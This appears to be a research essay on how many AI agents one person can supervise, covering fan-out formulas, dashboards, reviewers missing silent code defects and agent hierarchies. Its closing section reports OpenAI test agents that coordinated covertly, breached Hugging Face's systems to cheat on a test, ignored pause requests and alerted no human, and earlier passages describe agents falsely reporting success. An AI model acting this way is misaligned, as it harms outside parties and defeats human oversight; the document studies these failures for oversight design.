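An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each agent in the example waits 3 minutes, fan-out falls from 6 to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3. Each agent's cycle of working, waiting and receiving attention then takes 15 minutes. Three agents need 6 minutes of attention per cycle, so the supervisor is busy only 40% of the time. A manager might see spare capacity and assign more agents, when the problem is that the supervisor is slow to notice requests.

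#### Four drones and twelve people

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulated air-combat mission. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones that had to strike targets on a schedule. Each person used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version:

- a table of times and targets
- a graphical timeline with the same information
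- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods and recommended schedule changes
- a timeline with management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Everyone completed an easier session and a harder one. Waits averaged 264 seconds for problems that people hadn't noticed and 35 seconds for problems in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

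When Cummings and Mitchell included waits in the formula for the harder session, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The fall was smallest for management by exception. Automating routine actions reduced waiting, but people still had to notice when a route or schedule needed to change.

The version with recommendations was meant to help people prepare for busy periods, but they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed other problems. In the harder session, drones waited in queues significantly longer with this version than under management by exception.

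With only three people per version, the exact percentages could easily change in a larger experiment. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred that someone had missed a problem whenever a drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing, but some of those people may have noticed the problem and been thinking about it. Because everyone supervised four drones, the experiment didn't test whether the predicted capacities were right.

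#### Why the wait depends on the number of agents

A wait measured with one number of agents may not apply to another. Suppose that working and interaction times in the example vary at random around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes. The supervisor notices every request immediately and deals with requests in order. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes that both times follow exponential distributions, gives these results:

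| Agents | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait | Fan-out if the formula includes that wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 3.1 |

Six agents wait almost 3 minutes each, even though this supervisor never misses anything, because requests sometimes arrive together. With the wait measured for six agents, the formula would give a limit of three. With four agents the wait is shorter, and the formula gives a limit of at least four. Cummings and Mitchell say that their formula gives an upper limit, not an exact prediction, which seems sensible because the wait depends so much on the size of the group.

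Agents can shorten the queue by asking less often. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots decide whether to interrupt the operator. This reduced the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with putting every request in a first-come, first-served queue. The danger for oversight is that an agent will decide not to ask about something the supervisor needed to know.

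### Leaving the supervisor some time

A supervisor who is busy all the time can't deal with anything unexpected. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, one of them co-written by Cummings, in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

If the agents in the example never have to wait, four of them take up 8 of every 12 minutes, or 67% of the supervisor's time, and five would take up 83%. A 70% limit therefore allows four agents, while the basic formula allows six because it assumes the supervisor can be busy 100% of the time. Those studies don't establish 70% as a precise threshold for people who supervise software agents, but it is a more sensible starting point than 100%.

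The percentage also doesn't measure what the supervisor does with the remaining time. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited longest while people appeared to be doing nothing. Limiting how busy supervisors are can give them time to look for problems, but they may not use it that way.

### What the supervisor believes about the agents

Olsen and Wood's participants stepped in before their robots got stuck, so how long people left the robots alone didn't depend only on the robots' abilities. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a new model that separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long the supervisor believes it can. Earlier models combine the two in a single neglect time.

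Suppose an agent can work alone for 10 minutes, but the supervisor trusts it for only 4. If each check takes 2 minutes, the supervisor has time for 4/2 + 1 = 3 agents instead of 6. Better agents wouldn't help, because the supervisor would still check them every 4 minutes. It might help to give the supervisor more experience with the agents or evidence of how long they work reliably.

Perkins and colleagues use "potential fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person could supervise, given the robots' abilities. The number a person actually supervises falls further below this as the gap widens between what the supervisor believes the robots can do and what they can actually do. In their study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed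 the improvement in a second setting.

Trusting agents too little and trusting them too much call for opposite remedies. A supervisor who trusts them too little wastes time on unnecessary checks, while one who trusts them too much may take on too many, and the agents will then spend part of their time working below standard. Knowing only that a supervisor returns every 4 minutes isn't enough to tell whether that is too often, too rarely or exactly right.

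### When the number of agents changes

Supervisors may also find the same number of agents harder or easier to follow depending on how many they were supervising just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, with two studies of 16 and 18 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

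In the first study, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by at most two between clips. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people generally reported equal or lower workload after an increase and equal or higher workload after a decrease. Someone who goes from twelve drones to ten may therefore find ten more demanding than someone who had ten all along. Accuracy changed little.

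The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16. The workload pattern still appeared when the number changed by four, but not when it changed by eight or more. With these larger changes, people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but they found that the differences shrank. They suggest that a big change shocks people into a mental reset, and they still count the result as support for their hypothesis. They compare averages without reporting significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

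The researchers acknowledge that software can do most monitoring of this kind, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. The studies don't establish a maximum number of agents, but they do give a reason to add agents gradually and to remember that a supervisor may not recover as soon as a few agents leave.

### Agents that depend on one another

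The basic formula applies to independent agents. Crandall and colleagues' 2005 paper defines robots as independent if no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. In its final experiment, where the robots were not independent, the researchers used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would finish a search with three robots. Most predictions were close, but in more complex mazes, teams whose robots needed frequent instructions finished sooner than predicted.

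Any robot could collect any target, so people placed the robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one. People could ignore the other robots in the meantime. Dependence can therefore reduce a supervisor's work if agents can substitute for one another.

Supervision usually takes more work when agents have to coordinate their actions, which is Sycara and Lewis's O(>n) case. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* associates fan-out with the O(n) case, in which robots are independent. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 pairs and 100 agents have 4,950.

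Suppose that in each 12-minute round of the example, the supervisor also spends 1 minute on every pair of agents, checking that their work is compatible. Three agents then take 9 minutes, 6 for individual attention and 3 for their pairs. Four would take 14 minutes, 8 for individual attention and 6 for their pairs, so the limit falls from six agents to three.

Improving the individual agents helps much less when they need coordinating. If interaction time fell from 2 minutes to 1, the number of independent agents one person can supervise would rise from 6 to 11. The number of agents that need coordinating would rise only from 3 to 4, because most of the supervisor's work is coordinating pairs of agents. For one person to supervise many more, a company would have to separate the agents' tasks or let software coordinate them.

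Coordination demand measures the actual burden on the supervisor, while counting pairs gives only the worst case. An agent's coordination demand is the share of its neglect time that the supervisor must spend coordinating other agents with it. If the supervisor spends 4 of agent A's 10 minutes of neglect time adjusting the agents that share its files, A's coordination demand is 0.4, and the supervisor has 6 minutes left for unrelated agents. A value of 0 means A needs no coordination, and 1 means coordination takes up all the time between A's turns. Sycara and Lewis's two box-pushing robots would reach 1 under manual control.

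A related measure, team attention demand, also includes the time spent on A. Here it is (4 + 2)/(10 + 2) = 0.5, so the joint task takes half of the supervisor's time.

Both measures record only what the supervisor did, so they miss coordination that the agents needed but didn't get. If two coding agents make incompatible changes and nobody notices, their measured coordination demand is zero. A low value could mean that the agents coordinate well or that the supervisor is neglecting them, so it should be read alongside the quality of the finished work.

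### Agents that report success while failing

Neglect time is hardest to measure when an agent goes wrong without showing it. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be performing well because it is rapidly approaching its target, but it is heading into a dead end and will have to turn back. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, so they could treat movement as progress. Activity is a less reliable sign of progress for a coding agent, which can keep editing files and report that every test has passed after it has misunderstood the task.

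Suppose such an agent goes wrong after 10 minutes but keeps reporting success until the supervisor checks its work at 60 minutes. Its neglect time appears to be 60 minutes, so the formula gives a fan-out of 60/2 + 1 = 31. But if the supervisor checks 31 of these agents in turn, an average of 25 will be producing bad work at any moment, and nothing on the supervisor's screen will show that they need help. The other six match the fan-out for the agents' real neglect time of 10 minutes, which is 10/2 + 1 = 6.

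For such an agent, neglect time should end when its work stops being acceptable, whatever the agent reports. A company could estimate this by adapting Crandall and colleagues' method, in which people left robots alone for set periods and the researchers measured how performance declined. The company could stop agents after 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes and have someone who knows the task check the work thoroughly. Neglect time would end when the share of acceptable work fell below the company's standard. The estimate would apply only to similar tasks, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the agents.

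Interaction time also has to include the checking needed to catch a false report. If checking adds 5 minutes to the usual 2, and the agent's real neglect time is 10 minutes, fan-out is 10/7 + 1, or about 2.4. The supervisor could therefore manage two agents.

### Why published limits differ so much

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control at once. *Plan or not* (2014) gives a fan-out of 1.66 for a search-and-rescue robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which people controlled 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Olsen and Wood's fan-out results ranged from about 1 to 9 with the same basic controls, depending on the robot, the maze and the display. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one limit for every situation.

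These numbers also measure different things. Olsen and Wood counted robots that were moving, while the 2011 experiment tested which team size scored best. Neither measured how many robots a person could watch closely enough to catch a hidden mistake.

People have supervised the largest numbers of agents by controlling groups instead of individuals. In the OFFSET exercises, for example, one commander directed about a hundred vehicles. If one 2-minute interaction can redirect a group of 20 agents, and the group can then work alone for 10 minutes, the formula allows one supervisor to handle six groups, or 120 agents instead of six individual agents, with the same interaction time.

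Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extends the newer model to group commands and finds a measurable trade-off. Commanding groups lets one person manage more agents but makes it harder to observe and direct any one of them. The supervisor with 120 agents could give every group a new instruction in 12 minutes, but spending 2 minutes on each agent's work would take four hours.

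## Whether better information leads to better intervention

A supervisor who can't spend four hours reading the work of 120 agents needs a quicker way to find out what they are doing. Plans, explanations and dashboards are meant to provide one, on the assumption that a supervisor who understands more will catch and correct more errors. That assumption combines four outcomes: knowing an agent's status, predicting what it will do next, detecting an error and correcting it. Studies often measure one or two of these and draw conclusions about the rest.

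Wang and colleagues describe a failed run that shows how much the four can differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and then the run ended.

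A good dashboard would have shown a supervisor this agent's status, and the supervisor could have correctly predicted that the agent would keep waiting. But neither the status nor the prediction would have revealed that the question had gone to the wrong person. Anyone who discovered this would have had to ask the real Alex and also restore the account's old name.

### A dashboard for parallel coding agents

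ParallelPilot, a research tool from Microsoft, mostly provides status information. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. At those speeds, the three agents that their interviewees typically ran would together write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as one person can read.

The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 spent an average of 45% of their coding time running several agents in parallel, often to avoid sitting idle while one agent worked. They had invented their own ways of keeping up. Eleven divided the code so that agents would not touch each other's work, seven kept text files of decisions and results, and ten arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance. They still missed updates when they looked away. Long and colleagues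 sorted these habits into planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging, and built a tool to support them.

The developer first pastes the tasks into a planning interface. A language model identifies tasks that change the same file or depend on another task's result, then proposes an order for the tasks and an agent for each. The developer can revise this plan before starting the agents. A logger keeps a raw record of each session, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a brief summary. A dashboard shows each task as done, running or next. When an agent asks a question, its card turns yellow and blinks, and the developer can open that agent's terminal with one click.

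In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company tried the tool on two small applications, a dating site and a shopping site. Each application came with six tickets, or requests for changes. The developers had 20 minutes for each, using ParallelPilot for one and only a standard coding assistant for the other, and the researchers varied the order. The first two rows below come from logs, and the rest are the developers' own ratings from 1 to 7:

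| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not |
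| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot than with the standard assistant, and 14 of the 16 preferred it. The tool evidently made it easier to keep agents busy. But when the researchers asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the standard assistant.

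The interviews suggest that the dashboard may even have removed useful mental work. Some developers said that tracking the agents by hand had forced them to work out what each one was doing, and that they did this less with the dashboard. One described "giving up my internal representation". Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. These are the impressions of a few people after 20 minutes, but they fit Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people lose awareness when they receive information passively.

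#### What the test could not measure

The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in control from ParallelPilot. The ratings record how developers felt, and someone can feel in control of an agent that is making a mistake. The tasks were also short enough for developers to remember what each agent was doing without much help, so the logs might be more useful over a whole day.

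Other features of the study's design affect the 63%. Fourteen developers finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so some might have done more if there had been more tickets. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking the assistant which tasks shared a file. Both effects would make the tool look less useful than it was. However, nearly all the developers were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and people with a well-practised system of their own might gain less. The study also cannot separate the effects of the planning, the logs and the dashboard, because developers always used them together.

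For oversight, the study's most serious gap is that it did not require developers to review the code. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes, but did not measure whether developers could tell good changes from bad ones. A ticket with a hidden fault could therefore count as finished. If developers complete 63% more work per minute while the agents' error rate and the share of errors that developers catch stay the same, 63% more errors go uncaught per minute.

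### What developers check

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 already had more information than they used. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

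The developers skimmed because reviewing unfamiliar code is slow. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program just to change a font size. Developers also felt they had to review everything again each time an agent fixed a fault, in case the fix had changed something else. Many therefore relied on the plan or the test results instead of the code.

Reading everything didn't guarantee a sound judgment either. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they had limited ability to judge it. Another developer gave two agents the same request and became more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but agents that misread the request in the same way will also agree.

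Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had years of programming experience. One developer who worked on a larger system did read and approve every line, so these habits are not universal. The interviews also can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

### Confident about faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss such mistakes. They had 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, one that the check did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the check did not guarantee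 correct code.

In one task, the program had to turn a member's charges into a running balance, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants readily identified the defects that failed the check, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the code was ready.

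Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---:|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. Most participants checked, so laziness was not the main problem. Many reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code, which gave them more information but not the kind that would expose the fault. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that exposed it, and in 2 of the 36 where they did not.

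That comparison probably exaggerates the value of the evidence, because better programmers are more likely to think of the right test. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing how agents behave seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the work they are doing.

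Careful checking also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though the repair itself presumably took some of the extra time. For someone overseeing many agents, five more minutes per task would lengthen interaction time and reduce fan-out.

Halfway through the study, participants saw how well their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

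A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

The exact rates wouldn't apply to ordinary work. The researchers planted the defects in very small programs, and the share that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But each person supervised a single agent with nothing else to do, whereas a supervisor of many agents would have to divide their attention among them.

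### Explanations for novices and experts

Explanations could help where a status display doesn't, by showing how an agent makes its decisions. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy et al., 2022) tested this in Minecraft with two kinds of explanation. One was a short phrase giving the result of the agent's current decision, and the other was a diagram of its decision rules with the branch in use highlighted.

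In the first experiment, 48 people watched a person and an agent build a house in a game, and answered questions whenever the researchers paused it. Both explanations helped people understand the agent's decisions, but only the diagram helped them predict its behaviour. Neither explanation helped them know what was happening at that moment, since they could already see the game from the agent's point of view.

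In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the agent as quickly as they could. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram did not make them faster. Experts took longer when they had explanations. They could probably already guess what a cooperative agent would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved.

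The diagram had helped people predict what the agent would do in the first experiment, but it didn't make either group faster in the second. People also rated the agent as more intelligent when they had the diagram, although it was the same agent every time. The groups were small, and the researchers divided people into them only after seeing the building times. Because the experiment measured speed, experts might still need an explanation to find a fault in a bad agent, even if reading one for a good agent would slow them down. Gu and colleagues' house-building task, which was developed from this one, also works with a language-model agent but has no results with people yet.

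### Explanations of wrong answers

Experiments with language models come closer to testing error detection, though most involve one person judging one answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT became less accurate when its answers were wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Such explanations can improve the average result if the model is usually right, while making its errors harder to stop.

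*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when people saw a model's answers without explanations. On 122 low-confidence items, seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but didn't help meaningfully when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the problem without the model's answers avoided the imbalance, but their accuracy stayed close to what it was with no help. Hiding the agent's answer may therefore protect a supervisor's independence without making them better at the task.

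### Evidence that people can check cheaply

The refund test shows what more useful information might look like. The supervisor only needs to know that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out, and can read the result in a few seconds without understanding the program or trusting the agent's account of it. Someone still has to think of the test, and many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fell short at that step.

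Software could help by showing what the existing checks leave out. A supervisor who reads "completed, all checks passed" on a dashboard card may move on, whereas "refunds not tested" gives them something specific to try. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements this way but have not tested whether it works. The list would also have to come from the original requirements, because an agent that had overlooked refunds would probably leave them off its own list.

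Sources can provide the same kind of evidence for factual answers. *Is That Clear?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Both findings can hold if sources help mainly the people who open them. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim is therefore likely to help more than a list of ten documents.

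How people work before they see an answer may also matter. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed three tasks with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who absorbed less of it tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after verifying the model's response, while those who absorbed more kept going back to the response. The study did not assign these habits, so more careful people may simply have had both better habits and better results.

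Designers can try to encourage people to reason about a model's answers. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which questions that prompted this reasoning made people better at spotting flawed claims.

### Correcting an error after finding it

Detecting a problem is usually harder than correcting it, but detection doesn't guarantee a correction. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues recognised a silent defect in 30 cases but failed to fix it in four of them. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that redirecting an agent mid-task was unreliable. One said that giving the agent the right context did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

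Restarting an agent helps only if it removes the cause of the failure. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. They judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 others the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They used a language model to make these judgments, so the numbers are approximate.

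To correct an error, a supervisor needs to know which decision introduced it and what the agent has changed since. In the Alex Turner run, that means knowing about the decision to rename the account, the misdirected message and the account's original name. A detailed log would contain the decision and the message, but the supervisor could restore the account only if the log also recorded its original name.

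## Whether assigned roles hold when agents organise themselves

A supervisor can more easily trace an error to the decision that caused it when they know which agent was supposed to make that decision. In a designed hierarchy, someone writes this down before the work starts. But by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had run thousands of agents that mostly decided among themselves which agent did what. If agents can do that well, people may not need to design a structure for them.

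### Designed and self-made structure

Moore makes the usual case for designing the hierarchy, which is that it establishes which agent guides which and so reduces the indecision that can arise among equals. It also gives people a natural place to introduce their own intentions into the system. A leaderless group copes better with the loss of a member but can become less efficient as it grows. For a supervisor, the main attraction of a hierarchy is that it is easy to follow. If the agent that writes tests starts editing the payment system, the supervisor can see that something is wrong, whereas in a group without assigned roles that agent might just have been the one that was free.

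Moore offers no measurements and doesn't claim that people must assign every role. He describes ROMA, a 2020 system whose agents learned to specialise and could change roles as they worked, which improved their performance on complex team tasks.

For about a year, Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, wrote that people would have to manage agents much as they manage staff, and that an effective group of agents would have to be built carefully, like a company. In October 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he had been wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". He calls this a case of the Bitter Lesson, the observation that better machine learning and more computing power repeatedly outperform elaborate rules written by people.

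He changed his mind because of how OpenAI produced the proof it announced on 8 September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged some 2.7 million messages, which would take a person a month to read at one per second without sleeping. OpenAI set the goals, put the agents into a few groups, redirected them once and had its coding tool, Codex, pass the best ideas between groups, while the agents arranged the rest themselves.

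Mollick argues that much of management exists because people have their own goals, keep information to themselves and find that communicating takes a lot of effort, and that agents have fewer of these problems. He says he doesn't know how well self-organising agents would handle the long, dull work that fills most of an organisation's time, and that their goals as a group can still conflict with those of the people they work for. He therefore claims that organising agents is no longer the hard part, which doesn't mean that they are easy to supervise. A proof also suits self-organised work unusually well, because mathematicians can check it without knowing how the agents divided the job.

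Understanding AI, another newsletter, draws on podcast interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown to explain how the company's agents came to work this way. In June 2025, Brown compared AI systems to cavemen because they worked in isolation, and he thought most attempts to make them cooperate needed too much human guidance to scale. At its developer conference that year, OpenAI still presented multi-agent AI as a formal hierarchy. It now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown said this was very difficult because earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from peers disrupted their reasoning.

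On this account, the agents' self-organisation comes from training and is not spontaneous. OpenAI has moved part of the design from assigned roles to training, where a supervisor has no say in it and can't easily see what the agents learned.

Brown gives the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the proof, which he attributes mostly to a stronger model, and he said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and groups of 10 or 30 caught up with groups of 100 if they had more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the speed of a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows with its size raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.7, so ten times as many agents would work about three to five times as fast. However, a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that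 teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time.

A company may therefore find it worth waiting until tomorrow for thirty agents to finish what a hundred could finish tonight, because a person has a better chance of following the smaller group.

### What a hierarchy can hide

A clear organisation chart doesn't guarantee that warnings travel up it. Suppose the supervisor and every coordinating agent each direct ten agents. The supervisor then directs 10, those direct 100, and those direct 1,000, so three levels are enough to reach a group that nobody could supervise one by one. An agent at the bottom that notices a fault reports it to the agent above, which may or may not mention it in its own report, and so on up to the supervisor. If each of the three reports preserves a warning 90% of the time, independently of the others, the share that reaches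 the supervisor is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If warnings passed through three reports in turn and each report preserved 90% of them, about 73% would reach the supervisor. The 90% figure is illustrative, but small losses add up quickly. For 95% of warnings to reach the supervisor, each report would have to preserve more than 98%.

A flatter hierarchy loses fewer warnings. With two levels and about 32 agents under each coordinating agent, the supervisor could still reach 1,000 agents and would hear 81% of the warnings, but would have 32 reports to read instead of ten. According to Moore, leaders lose touch with what is happening if they hear too little from below, and can't cope if they hear too much.

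The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption of independence. If it held, repetition would help a great deal, because when ten agents in ten separate branches notice the same fault, the chance that all ten warnings get lost is 0.271¹⁰, or about two in a million. But agents built on the same model share the same training, so they are likely to misjudge the same things. Suppose the model always treats one kind of fault as too minor to mention, and that kind accounts for a tenth of all warnings. The first report then drops every warning of that kind, and the later reports lose nothing more. The supervisor hears 90% of the warnings, which looks better than 73%, but never hears about that kind of fault, however many agents notice it. Adding another agent on the same model to check the reports wouldn't help.

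Real systems presumably fall between these two cases. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents usually failed to act on evidence of the error, so many warnings may never reach a report. But that analysis doesn't show whether hierarchies lose more warnings than flat groups. Nor do the results from Anthropic and from Microsoft and Berkeley, which concern scores and speed. A fair test would be to plant the same error in a hierarchy and a flat group of the same agents, then measure how many agents acted on it and how long the supervisor took to hear about it.

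The two arrangements probably fail differently. In a hierarchy, a mistaken agent at the bottom at first misleads only the agent above it, while a mistake at the top reaches everyone. In a flat group with a shared message board, any agent's mistake can reach everyone.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service they all used. Hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

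Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while it was growing.

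Nobody had given these agents roles in a team, but they soon gave roles to one another. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. It assigned work as a coordinating agent would, but it did not also report to a person.

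The agents also named owners for shared resources and posted messages to hold or veto one another's actions. These conventions sometimes worked well. When the owner of one shared file went quiet, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and took the silence as consent. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. They had organised themselves into something like a hierarchy, but it was rather disorderly and had no supervisor.

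OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes several agents that refused to take part after describing the activity as unethical. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. In an example from OpenAI, an agent wrote that it should not interfere with an outside company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

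No agent alerted a person. A scan of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

#### How long people took to understand it

OpenAI's technical report supplies most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
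|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The company did not yet understand the wider implications |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert found agents using a message board during a test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
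| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach about eight weeks after the first sighting and a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some should have prompted an earlier response.

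Staff saw a message board in May, and responders identified one again on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in July were not aware of its existence or significance. The delay arose partly because the warning did not pass between levels of a human organisation, which could also happen among 1,000 agents.

### A mistake that hundreds of agents shared

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a shortcut to the answers for their tasks. They could have submitted those answers and passed, but they believed OpenAI's scoring program would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which didn't exist, and attacked another company in the process.

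The agents took this belief from a published paper about the test and repeated it to newcomers. Their agreement was poor evidence for it, because they had relied on the same paper and about 95% of them ran on the same model.

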